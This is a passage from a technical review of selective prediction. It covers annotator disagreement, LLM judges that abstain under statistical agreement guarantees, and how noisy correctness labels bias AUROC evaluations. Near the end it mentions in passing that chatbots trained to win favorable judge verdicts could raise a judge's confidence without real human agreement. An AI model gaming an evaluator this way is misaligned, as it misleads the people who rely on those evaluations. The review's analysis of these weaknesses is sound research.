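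| Ibrahim and Zaki | No | Confidence returned with the answer | Spread of five scores | 0.03 to 0.14, in the unexpected direction |

### Which explanations the data can test

Anand and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the classifier gave to the reference label, averaged over training. A selective system instead compares its threshold with the classifier's confidence in the predicted label. If a classifier gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.9 and the majority chose "offensive", its confidence is 0.1 by Anand and colleagues' definition, but a selective system would use 0.9 and answer. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that most other work measures confidence in the predicted label.

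This definition can create a correlation by itself. Suppose half the posts are unanimous and half are disputed, and a two-label classifier always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9. It matches the majority on 95% of the unanimous posts and 65% of the disputed ones. No confidence threshold could separate the two groups, because the classifier's confidence in its predicted label is always 0.9. But the average probability of the reference label is 0.86 on unanimous posts and 0.62 on disputed ones, and its correlation with unanimity is 0.375. This correlation is as large as the lowest of the three published coefficients, and it arises entirely because the classifier makes more errors on disputed posts.

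The hate-speech results fit this explanation. Anand and colleagues and Khurana and colleagues both used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and trained on aggregated labels, but only the group that measured confidence in the reference label found a clear link between confidence and annotator agreement. The comparison is imperfect because Khurana and colleagues added posts from a second dataset, used two labels instead of three, and reported no correlation coefficient.

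But the definition alone can't explain the politeness result. Accuracy on that task was also unrelated to disagreement, with correlations of −0.01 for Jev and −0.03 for Claude Opus 5. If a model's errors and its confidence are both unrelated to disagreement, its confidence in the reference label will probably be unrelated too.

The politeness scale may be part of the reason, because the spread of scores may not show whether people would choose different labels. Scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have a large spread, yet all five people may consider the request impolite. Scores of 12, 12, 13, 13 and 14 have a small spread but could fall on both sides of a boundary between two classes. Converting each person's score to one of the three labels and repeating the correlation would test this explanation.

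Training on the task's labels seems to matter less. On the cyberbullying comments, the correlation was 0.116 for a classifier trained on majority labels and 0.117 for one trained on the share of annotators who chose each label. Two language models with no training on these labels had correlations of opposite sign, with magnitudes of 0.10 and 0.15. But on ChaosNLI, Kohli found that training on label shares made a model's uncertainty follow disagreement more closely, especially with 20 or more labels per item, whereas the cyberbullying comments had only five each.

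The form of the confidence score doesn't explain the politeness result either. Language models tend to state a few round values, and the many ties could hide a relationship, but Jev's scores vary almost continuously and its correlation was 0.07, in the middle of the group. A shortage of annotators is also not enough to explain the result. The hate-speech posts averaged only 2.3 labels each, compared with five scores per politeness request, yet they had the highest of Anand and colleagues' three correlations.

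Finally, a narrow range of disagreement weakens any correlation. The cyberbullying study kept only comments that at least three of five annotators considered bullying, which removed most of the easy cases. All five agreed on the severity of only 4% of the remaining comments. Computing the correlation over the whole corpus would show how much this matters. The narrow range is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the model's uncertainty also failed to separate the quarter of comments on which at least four annotators agreed from the rest (AUROC 0.54).

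Some systems abstain more often on items that annotators disagree about. In Jung and colleagues' study, for example, annotators agreed less on the comparisons that the judges abstained on than on those the judges decided. Whether this happens has to be checked for each task and confidence score.

Anand and colleagues also represented disagreement by training DisCo, a model that predicts the label a particular annotator would give. On posts where the first classifier had given the majority label a probability below 0.5, DisCo was more confident in the labels of annotators who had voted against the majority. They see this as evidence that DisCo learned from views that a majority vote discards. But some of the effect probably comes from how they chose the posts, because the first classifier had leaned against the majority label on all of them, and another model that reads the same text would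 tend to do the same.

### Crowd-Calibrator

If ordinary confidence doesn't identify disputed items, a separate model could predict them. Khurana and colleagues built Crowd-Calibrator for this purpose, and it works in three steps:

1. A base classifier, trained on majority labels, gives each possible label a probability. Call this distribution $p$.
2. A "crowd estimator" predicts how a crowd of people would divide over the same labels. Call this distribution $q$.
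3. The system measures the distance between $p$ and $q$, usually adds the entropy of $p$, and abstains if the total exceeds a threshold $t$.

The version with entropy therefore answers only when

$$D(p, q) + H(p) \le t.$$

The crowd estimator needs many labels per annotator or per item, which most datasets lack. For hate speech, Khurana and colleagues found 24 annotators across two other datasets who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts. They trained a small network to imitate each annotator and combined the 24 predictions. For textual inference, they trained one network on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, to predict directly what share of annotators chose each label.

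The four invented posts below show what affects the score. The distance is calculated the same way as DistCE, and the entropy uses natural logarithms.

| Post | Model's probability of "hate" | Predicted share of people who would choose "hate" | Distance | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and people agree | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| People are divided | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
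| Model and people are both divided | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| People reject the model's answer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system answers only the first post. Without the entropy term it would also answer the third, where the model and the crowd are both split 55 to 45, so the distance between them is zero. Ordinary confidence can't distinguish the first, second and fourth posts, because it is 95% for all three. The fourth post's score is high because nearly all the people disagree with the model, not because they are divided among themselves. Crowd-Calibrator's single score therefore reflects both disagreement among people and likely errors by the model.

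Its results were best on data unlike the base classifier's training data. The table gives the AUROC for separating the base classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. The first four rows cover hate-speech data and the last three cover textual inference.

| Test data | Ordinary confidence | Best version of Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| Davidson | 0.569 | 0.617 |
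| Founta | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| HateCheck | 0.556 | 0.830 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.672 | 0.756 |
| ANLI | 0.450 | 0.529 |
| WANLI | 0.629 | 0.635 |

On familiar hate-speech data, ordinary confidence did slightly better than the best version of Crowd-Calibrator, letting the classifier answer 48.4% of the posts at 95% accuracy, compared with 47.8%. Crowd-Calibrator's largest practical gain was on ChaosNLI, where coverage at 90% accuracy rose from 8% to 36%, although the test set had only 312 items. On ANLI, even its best version ranked answers only a little better than chance.

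The results in the right-hand column are optimistic because each is the best of several versions on that test set. Khurana and colleagues also chose which group of annotators to use for each unfamiliar hate-speech dataset by looking at the results. They concede that the best combination depends largely on the dataset, so a new user wouldn't know in advance which to pick.

It is also unclear whether the gains come from modelling disagreement. The crowd estimator learns from labelled data that the base classifier was not trained on, so it may help mainly by acting as a second classifier. A classifier trained on majority labels from the same extra data might detect many of the same errors. Ordinary confidence uses none of this data, so outperforming it doesn't show that modelling disagreement helps. The increase on HateCheck, from near chance to 0.83, seems more likely to come from the extra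 training data than from predicting which posts divide people.

Khurana and colleagues tried a simpler way to make the model reflect disagreement, training the base classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label. Its calibration improved slightly, but coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 48% to 32%. The shares came from at most five annotators per post.

### Which comments a moderator should see

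*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* tested more directly whether annotator disagreement is a good reason to abstain. Its models graded cyberbullying comments as mild, moderate or severe, and sent some to a human moderator. One rule selected the comments on which the model was least confident. Another selected those with the highest entropy among five annotators' labels, which a real system wouldn't have in advance. A third combined the two rankings.

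When 30% of comments went to moderators, the model's accuracy on the rest was 77.0% when model confidence determined which comments to send and 75.0% when the annotators' actual disagreement did. Combining the two gave 77.2%, which was indistinguishable from confidence alone. Disagreement did worse even though it had an advantage in this test. Sending the most disputed comments to moderators removes those whose majority label could easily have been different with other annotators, so the model is scored against more dependable labels.

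When moderators received half the comments, the combined rule reached 82.8%, against 79.7% for confidence alone, but part of the gain came from the easier test set. The study therefore bases its recommendation on the 30% result.

Disagreement was a poor guide to the model's errors because it was so common. About three quarters of the comments were contested, meaning that no severity level received four or more of the five labels. The model's error rate on these comments was 1.9 times as high as on the others. But if a rule sent 30% of all comments to moderators, chosen at random from the contested ones, the error rate on the remaining comments would fall by only about 6% in relative terms, for instance from 30% to 28%. Most of the contested comments would remain, and the rule would not distinguish those the model got wrong from those it got right.

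Model confidence can also fail as a selection rule. Ibrahim and Zaki had Jev judge how far people in peer-support conversations explored the other person's experience, which the dataset treats as part of empathy. Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those answers were right, about the same as its 37% accuracy over the whole task. Jev chose "no exploration" for 422 of the 498 items, although the three possible answers were equally common. The data don't include individual annotators' labels, so it's unclear whether people also found these items hard. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small set of labelled examples for each task before setting a threshold.

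### Hard for people or wrong for the model

A model can label an item correctly even when people disagree about it. For example, a model that answers "implies" for the ChaosNLI pair about the woman at the loom matches the majority label. If the system instead abstains and passes the pair to a random person, that person will match the label only 35% of the time.

A model can also be wrong on items that people find easy. All annotators may recognise a sarcastic compliment as an insult while a classifier labels it as praise. In Elangovan and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 3 was probably wrong on most of the sentence pairs where its label differed from the annotators' unanimous one. In the cyberbullying study, about 15% of the errors were on comments where at least four of the five annotators chose the same severity.

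These cases call for different decisions. Let $\pi(x)$ be the share of people who choose the majority label on item $x$, and $m(x)$ the probability that the model chooses it. If the majority label is the standard, passing the item to one random person changes the expected accuracy by

$$\pi(x) - m(x).$$

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right on each of two items. People agree unanimously on the first, so handing it to a person raises expected accuracy by 30 percentage points. They split 60/40 on the second, so handing it over lowers expected accuracy by 10 points. The first item is therefore the better one to hand over, even though the model is equally likely to be wrong on both. A rule that abstains when people disagree would hand over the second item instead.

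Human review of disputed items can still make sense if it gives more than one person's quick opinion. A panel can discuss the case, or an expert may know something the annotators didn't. An organisation may also want a person to be responsible for decisions that the public would dispute, even if that person is no more likely than the model to match a majority. In that case, the purpose of abstaining isn't to lower selective risk.

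### What happens after the handover

The formula assumes that people who review the items behave like the annotators who labelled them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that reviewers' accuracy also depends on the information the system gives them. Their system classified photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal, and passed about 1% of them to people. 198 online participants each judged 80 of these photographs, chosen so that the model was right on half.

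The participants saw each photograph with a message that said the model had deferred, gave the model's prediction, did both or did neither. The paper gives exact accuracies for the two conditions without a prediction, and the other two can be estimated from its averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

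Participants were more accurate when told that the model had deferred, but showing them its prediction made them less accurate. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had found an image difficult. The study's design may have enlarged this effect, because participants didn't know that the model had deferred on all 80 photographs. They may have assumed that the unmarked ones were easy and looked at them less carefully. In real use, reviewers would probably know that every photograph they receive is difficult.

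Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy overall, even though the prediction was right as often as it was wrong. When the model was right, its prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with no message. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points, to 41.9%. Without any message, 70% of people's answers matched the model's correct predictions but only 45% matched its incorrect ones, so the incorrect predictions could change more answers. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

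Even without seeing a prediction, participants were right on only 50.5% of the images the model got wrong, no better than guessing, compared with 66.3% of the images it got right. Shared errors like these inflate agreement between people and models, and here they also limit how many mistakes a handover can correct.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same message would work best in other settings. Two experts on the Serengeti images also did better when they knew about the deferral, but the messages affected each of them somewhat differently. More generally, labels from people working alone may not predict how accurate the same people will be as part of a selective system.

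*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* recommends a design in which the system selects comments by model confidence and shows moderators how annotators would probably split. The study didn't test this on moderators and warns that the displayed distribution could bias them. If 70% of the distribution is on "moderate", the display also reveals the model's top answer, and that kind of information made people less accurate in the Serengeti experiment.

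Cost estimates for human review can leave out reviewers' errors. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated the cost of having people review every item on which Jev's confidence was below 0.9. On the median task, accuracy would reach 94.4%, at $31 to $625 per 1,000 items depending on reviewers' pay. They state that this assumes reviewers are always right. In their study, Jev accepted a median of 37.6% of items, and its median accuracy on accepted items was 81.5%. On a task with both of these figures, total accuracy would be 93% with perfect reviewers but only 81% with reviewers who are right 80% of the time.

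## Guaranteeing agreement with humans by abstaining

A selective system needs a confidence threshold, and one that looks good on a small labelled sample may do worse on new cases. In a method they call selective evaluation, Jung and colleagues therefore set the threshold for a preference judge with a statistical test, which lets them guarantee a level of agreement with people. The guarantee covers only agreement, so the human label counts as the right answer.

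### From a labelled sample to a threshold

The user picks two numbers. The first, $\alpha$, is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people on the verdicts the judge gives. The second, $\delta$, is the acceptable chance that the method chooses a threshold at which the disagreement rate exceeds $\alpha$. People then label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of comparisons the judge will face. In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled comparisons and $\delta = 0.1$.

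For a threshold $\lambda$, let $n$ be the number of calibration items on which the judge's confidence is at least $\lambda$, and $k$ the number of those on which its verdict differs from the human label. The obvious rule, taking the loosest threshold at which $k/n$ is below $\alpha$, fails about half the time because $k/n$ is about as likely to be below the true disagreement rate as above it. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, this rule achieved a target of 85% agreement in only 54.4% of 1,000 random splits of ChatArena, a set of human choices between two chatbots' answers.

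Jung and colleagues replace the observed rate with an upper confidence bound:

$$\hat R^{+}(\lambda) = \sup\{R : \Pr(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. Suppose the judge accepts 200 calibration items and disagrees with people on 20 of them, an observed rate of 10%. If the true rate were 13.3%, there would be a 10% chance of seeing 20 or fewer disagreements, so the bound is 13.3%. The threshold passes if the user allows 15% disagreement but fails if the user allows only 10%. To pass at 10%, the judge could disagree on at most 14 of the 200 items, or 7%. With 200 disagreements in 2,000 accepted items, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the bound would be 10.9%.

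The bound is valid for one threshold. Someone who tries 1,000 thresholds and keeps any that passes is more likely to keep one that passed by luck. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, which would raise the bound for 20 disagreements in 200 to about 20%. Jung and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing instead. They list the thresholds in advance from strictest to loosest, test them in order at the full $\delta$, stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

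Very strict thresholds can accept too few items to pass the test. Even if the judge never disagrees with people, the bound stays above 10% until the judge has accepted 22 items, so a sequence that starts at a threshold with only five accepted items would stop immediately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, applied the same kind of test to an image classifier and skipped thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted items.

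### Simulated Annotators

How many verdicts the judge can give under a guarantee depends on the confidence score. Jung and colleagues found that a judge's probability for its own verdict was overconfident, as was the confidence it stated in words. Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge several times. Each prompt contains a few comparisons with the choices that one human annotator made, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose next. The confidence is the highest average probability over the $N$ prompts:

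$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x;\ \text{examples from annotator } j).$$

If five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.68, the average of the five, whereas a single prompt could have given 0.95.

With five annotators and five examples from each, GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, fell from 0.217 to 0.095, and its AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. The AUROC improvement matters more for coverage because the threshold comes from labelled data.

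Imitating people accounts for only part of the gain. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones, the calibration error on AlpacaEval was 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.705. Random choices produced about 85% of the improvement in calibration and 78% of the improvement in ranking, which suggests that most of the gain there comes from averaging over varied prompts. Real choices mattered more on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. Random choices raised the AUROC only from 0.731 to 0.734, while real ones raised it to 0.755.

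### A cascade of judges

A cheap judge can decide the easy comparisons and leave the rest to a more expensive one. In Jung and colleagues' cascade, Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

Each judge gets its own threshold, based on the calibration items that the earlier judges declined. With three judges, each test uses $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. This makes the tests stricter. For 20 disagreements in 200 items, the bound rises from 13.3% to 14.7%, just under a 15% limit.

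The table compares the cascade with GPT-4-turbo alone, with GPT-4-turbo's confidence threshold set at the target as if its confidence were calibrated. Auto-J is a benchmark for judges that also allows ties.

| Data | Target agreement | Cascade: coverage | Cascade: splits that met the target | GPT-4-turbo alone: coverage | GPT-4-turbo alone: splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
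| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 72.0% | 2.4% |

On ChatArena, the two cheaper judges gave 82.5% of the accepted verdicts. The cascade still cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every comparison, because each judge answered five prompts. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as the GPT-4-turbo baseline, and coverage was 60.9%. Using five prompts instead of one raised coverage by 2.3 points and more than quadrupled the cost.

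All three judges date from 2023, so the coverage figures are weak evidence about current models, although the testing procedure works with any judge. Judges as accurate as the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested might need to abstain much less to reach an 85% target.

The reported agreement is also closer to the target than it should be under this method. At 63.2% coverage, the cascade accepts about 316 of the 500 calibration items. A single judge that accepted 316 items would pass at $\alpha = 0.15$ only if it disagreed with people on at most 38 of them (12%), and the cascade's separate tests are stricter. Agreement on new comparisons should therefore average roughly 88% or more, but Jung and colleagues report 85.8%. The calibration sets may have been larger than stated, or the bound less strict than described.

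To see which items the cascade abstained on, the team collected three to five new labels for each of 600 ChatArena items and set the target at 90%. The average share of annotators who chose the majority answer was 0.815 on abstained items and 0.902 on accepted ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Annotators choosing at random would average between about 0.69 and 0.75, because the majority's share of so few labels is always fairly large. The cascade therefore abstained more on contested items, but it also abstained on many that people found clear. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.17, twice the difference between the two averages.

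### When agreement does not rise with confidence

In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue that the guarantee depends on monotonicity, meaning that disagreement with people falls as the confidence threshold rises. When they sorted GPT-4's verdicts into bins by confidence, agreement did not always increase from one bin to the next, even with Simulated Annotators.

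Confidence bins can be out of order without violating monotonicity, because each test uses all the items above a threshold. Suppose three equal groups, from most to least confident, have disagreement rates of 2%, 10% and 6%. The last two are out of order, but as the threshold drops to include each group, the overall rate goes from 2% to 6% and stays there, so it never falls. A second plot is more relevant because it shows agreement above the threshold. With Llama3-8B judging comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the source of ChatArena, that agreement did not rise consistently as the threshold rose.

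Jin and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many prompts, each containing a different subset of the examples from the simulated annotators. Training compares pairs of items, one on which the judge agreed with people and one on which it didn't. A pair counts as an error unless

$$C(\text{agreed}) \ge C(\text{disagreed}) + \gamma,$$

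where $C$ is the network's score and $\gamma$ is a margin. A large margin separates the two kinds of item more clearly but is harder to satisfy. The training procedure therefore adjusts the margin to balance the ranking errors against a penalty that grows with the network's weights and shrinks as the margin increases.

The learned score ranked verdicts better than Simulated Annotators for all five reported judges on all four datasets, raising AUROC by 0.03 to 0.10. With Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, for example, AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.706. The next table shows how often two cascades reached 85% agreement. With $\delta = 0.1$, at least 90% of the splits should reach it. The first cascade begins with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, the second begins with Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, and both end with GPT-OSS-120B. The HH-RLHF dataset contains human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

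| Data | First cascade, Simulated Annotators | First cascade, learned score | Second cascade, Simulated Annotators | Second cascade, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

The learned score did better in all eight settings, with coverage equal or up to six points higher. But it reached the guaranteed 90% in only two, the same two in which Simulated Annotators reached it.

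The improvement requires more computation and data. Five examples from each of five annotators give 155 subsets, so scoring one comparison takes 155 calls to the judge, compared with five for Simulated Annotators. The network also needs about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset, six times the size of the calibration set. A fairer test would give Simulated Annotators those examples as calibration data, which would tighten its bound.

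### What a violation costs

Fixed-sequence testing controls errors even if the disagreement rate is not monotonic in the threshold. A threshold is unsafe if its true disagreement rate exceeds $\alpha$. Every threshold before the first unsafe one in the testing order is safe, so the method can choose an unsafe threshold only if that first unsafe one passes. Its position doesn't depend on the calibration data, so the bound limits the chance that it passes to $\delta$.

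Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that testing thresholds in any order controls the error, as long as the researcher sets the order without looking at the calibration data. The order affects only how often the method finds a usable threshold, so a violation of monotonicity reduces coverage but the error guarantee still holds.

Fixed-sequence testing does not require monotone risk, but this is easy to miss in the literature. Jung and colleagues write that near-monotonic risk allows them to use the method. Their proof establishes the bound for one fixed threshold and then applies it to the threshold chosen from the data, without the step about the first unsafe threshold. Jin and colleagues reproduce that proof. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) introduces fixed-sequence testing as an improvement for monotone losses, which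 could also suggest that monotonicity is a condition.

The loss of coverage can be severe. Suppose a user allows 10% disagreement and considers three thresholds.

| Threshold | Share of items accepted | True disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 7% |
| None | 100% | 16% |

A threshold of 0.80 would meet the limit, but the method tests 0.95 first. With 1,000 calibration items, that test almost always fails, so the method stops and the judge answers nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that starts from several thresholds and divides $\delta$ among them. Starting at both 0.95 and 0.80 would find the usable threshold about 80% of the time.

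The protection depends on stopping at the first failure. A program that continues and takes the loosest threshold that passes is again picking the best of many tests.

Non-monotonicity alone therefore can't explain the low success rates that Jin and colleagues report. Some of the shortfall could come from how they count successes. They define success as meeting the target on the test items, so a safe threshold can fail by chance when the test set is finite. They may also count a split as a failure when the judge accepts nothing. Jung and colleagues seem to do so, because one of their baselines has 0% coverage and 0% success.

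One result rules out both explanations. When the first cascade used the judge's own probability as its confidence on HH-RLHF, it accepted 58.6% of items on average but met the target in none of the 1,000 splits. If the method had worked as described, at least 90% of the splits would have had a safe threshold, and many of those would have met the target on the test items. The calibration and test items may have differed systematically, or the implementation may have contained an error.

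Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the criticism to judges that must pick the best of 5 to 20 responses. They compared agreement at pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter threshold had the lower agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of pairs with five responses and 34% with 20. Their two-stage method first makes a shortlist that should contain the human choice with high probability, then picks one response from it or abstains. With ten responses and a target of 81% agreement, the two-stage versions met the target in 90–97% of splits, compared with 48–79% for the single-stage versions.

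Li and colleagues blame the single-stage failures on non-monotonicity, but some of their figures are impossible. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, they report that agreement under one single-stage version averaged 74% over the 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that it exceeded 81% in 47.6% of the splits. With that mean and standard deviation, no more than about 13% of the splits could have exceeded 81%, whatever the shape of the distribution and even allowing for rounding.

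Li and colleagues' guarantee requires a form of monotonicity. The shortlist contains the human choice at the promised rate over all items, but the guarantee requires that rate among the accepted items. They therefore assume that the shortlist misses the human choice less often as the confidence threshold rises. They support this assumption with measurements but do not prove it. The single-stage method avoids this assumption by testing final disagreement directly.

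### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the selected threshold $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{verdict} = \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \hat\lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for new comparisons from the same source as the calibration set. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the method finds a threshold with at least 85% agreement, or accepts nothing, for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. A user normally has only one calibration set and can't tell from it alone whether it is one of the unlucky ones.

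The 85% is an average. If 90% of the accepted comparisons are ordinary chat with 88% agreement and 10% are about code with 58% agreement, the overall rate is 85%. The guarantee holds, but someone who uses the judge only for code would overestimate its reliability. Checking agreement within a subgroup requires a separate test and enough calibration labels from that subgroup. The average is also a poor guide to a single verdict, since one that barely passes the threshold may be much less likely to match the human label than one far above it.

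In a cascade, the separate tests also cover each judge's own verdicts, so a strong last judge can't make up for a weak first one. The proof treats the calibration items that one judge abstains on as a fresh sample for the next, which is only approximately true because the labels of some of those items helped set that judge's threshold.

The meaning of agreement depends on the reference label. On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues used the majority choice of several annotators, but ChatArena has only one label per comparison, so the guarantee there covers agreement with one person's choice. Neither version guarantees that the verdict is true. If agreement is 85% and the labels are 90% accurate on the accepted items, the judge's accuracy on those items could be anywhere from 75% to 95% on a two-label task.

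### New chatbots and other changes

All of this assumes that new comparisons resemble the calibration set. In the example with chat and code, if code grew from 10% to 30% of the accepted comparisons, agreement would fall from 85% to 79% with no change in the judge or the threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by randomly dividing the chatbots in ChatArena into two groups, calibrating the cascade on answers from one group and testing it on answers from the other. The cascade met the 85% target in 91.0% of 1,000 splits, the same as before, but coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. It met a 90% target in 90.7% of splits, with 31.8% coverage.

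This test is relevant because people often use judges to evaluate models that didn't exist when the calibration labels were collected. It is a mild test, though, because a random division puts weak and strong chatbots in both groups, whereas new chatbots are often better than all the old ones, which could make their answers harder to tell apart. Both groups also used questions and human labels from the same dataset. The experiment didn't test a new subject, another language or annotators with different standards. Nor did it include chatbots trained to get favorable verdicts from the judge, whose answers could raise the judge's confidence without making people agree with its verdicts.

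The threshold is also valid only for the judge and prompt used to calibrate it. If a provider updates the model, a confidence of 0.9 may correspond to a different rate of agreement with humans, and the guarantee does not hold again until someone recalibrates the judge.

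## How wrong correctness labels distort tests of confidence scores

A guarantee of agreement is little use if the confidence score it relies on ranks cases badly, because the system then abstains on most of them. To compare confidence scores for free-text answers, researchers have a model answer a set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and compute the AUROC of each score. They usually mark the answers with an automatic judge. Of the 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 26 used a language model as the judge, 19 used a metric that counts words shared with a reference answer, and only 6 used human labels.

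A language-model judge typically receives the question, the reference answer and the new answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), for example, uses the judge only to check whether the two answers match, not to assess independently whether the new answer is right. An overlap metric returns a number, so the researcher also has to choose the minimum score for an answer to count as right. Both methods label some right answers as wrong and some wrong answers as right.

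### Random errors pull AUROC toward 0.5

Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers marked right that are wrong, and $\beta$ the share of answers marked wrong that are right. Suppose also that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, both among right answers and among wrong ones. The right answers it rejects then have the same distribution of confidence as the right answers it accepts, and the same holds for wrong answers.

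The observed AUROC compares one answer marked right with one marked wrong. There are four kinds of pair.

| Answer marked right is really | Answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer marked right has the higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ | True AUROC |
| Right | Right | $(1-\alpha)\beta$ | 1/2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | $\alpha(1-\beta)$ | 1/2 |
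| Wrong | Right | $\alpha\beta$ | 1 − true AUROC |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true AUROC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

The distance from 0.5 therefore shrinks by the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$. A useless score stays at 0.5, and every better score moves toward it.

Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85 and the judge flips 10% of labels at random. If half the answers are right, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10%, and the observed AUROC is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.1$, or 0.78. If 90% of the answers are right, the same judge lowers the observed AUROC much more, to about 0.67. Out of 1,000 answers, it marks 90 of the 900 right ones and 90 of the 100 wrong ones as wrong, so half of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

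| Answers really right | $\alpha$, 10% flipped | $\beta$, 10% flipped | Observed AUROC, 10% flipped | Observed AUROC, 2% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 5% | 21% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 98% | 0.2% | 84% | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The last column is close to the best that current practice achieves. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with a human annotator on 98% of answers to factual questions that have a single correct answer. If 90% of the answers are right and a judge that good makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong ones, it still lowers the measured AUROC from 0.85 to 0.79.

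An AUROC from a hard dataset therefore cannot be compared with one from an easy dataset, even with the same judge. A researcher who tests a weak model and a strong one on the same questions could conclude that the strong model's confidence is less informative, when the only difference is that the strong model is right more often.

### One error rate or two

The formula predates its use with language models. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derived an equivalent formula for training classifiers on mislabelled data in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, with separate error rates for the two marked groups. They credit *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) with the earlier result that a learner can maximise AUROC on such data without knowing the error rates.

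Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a version with a single flip rate $p$:

$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1-2p)\times\text{true AUROC} + p.$$

This is the two-rate formula with $\alpha = \beta = p$. If the judge flips right and wrong answers equally often, those equalities hold only when half the answers are right. The appendix mentions a "class balance assumption", but the main text omits it. At a 10% flip rate, the formula gives 0.78 whatever the model's accuracy. When 90% of answers are right, however, the observed value is 0.67.

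The assumption doesn't fit their own experiments, in which question-answering accuracy ranged from 54% to 96%. The highest figure was for Qwen2.5-32B on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. If a judge that flips 2% of labels marks 95.9% of answers as right, nearly half of the answers it marks as wrong are actually right. A true AUROC of 0.85 then appears as 0.68, while the single-rate formula predicts 0.84.

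Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive an expression that simplifies to the two-rate formula, but their names for the rates could lead readers to make a similar mistake. They call $\alpha$ the false positive rate, which usually means the share of wrong answers that the judge marks right. A reader who put the usual rates into their expression would get 0.78 in both worked cases.

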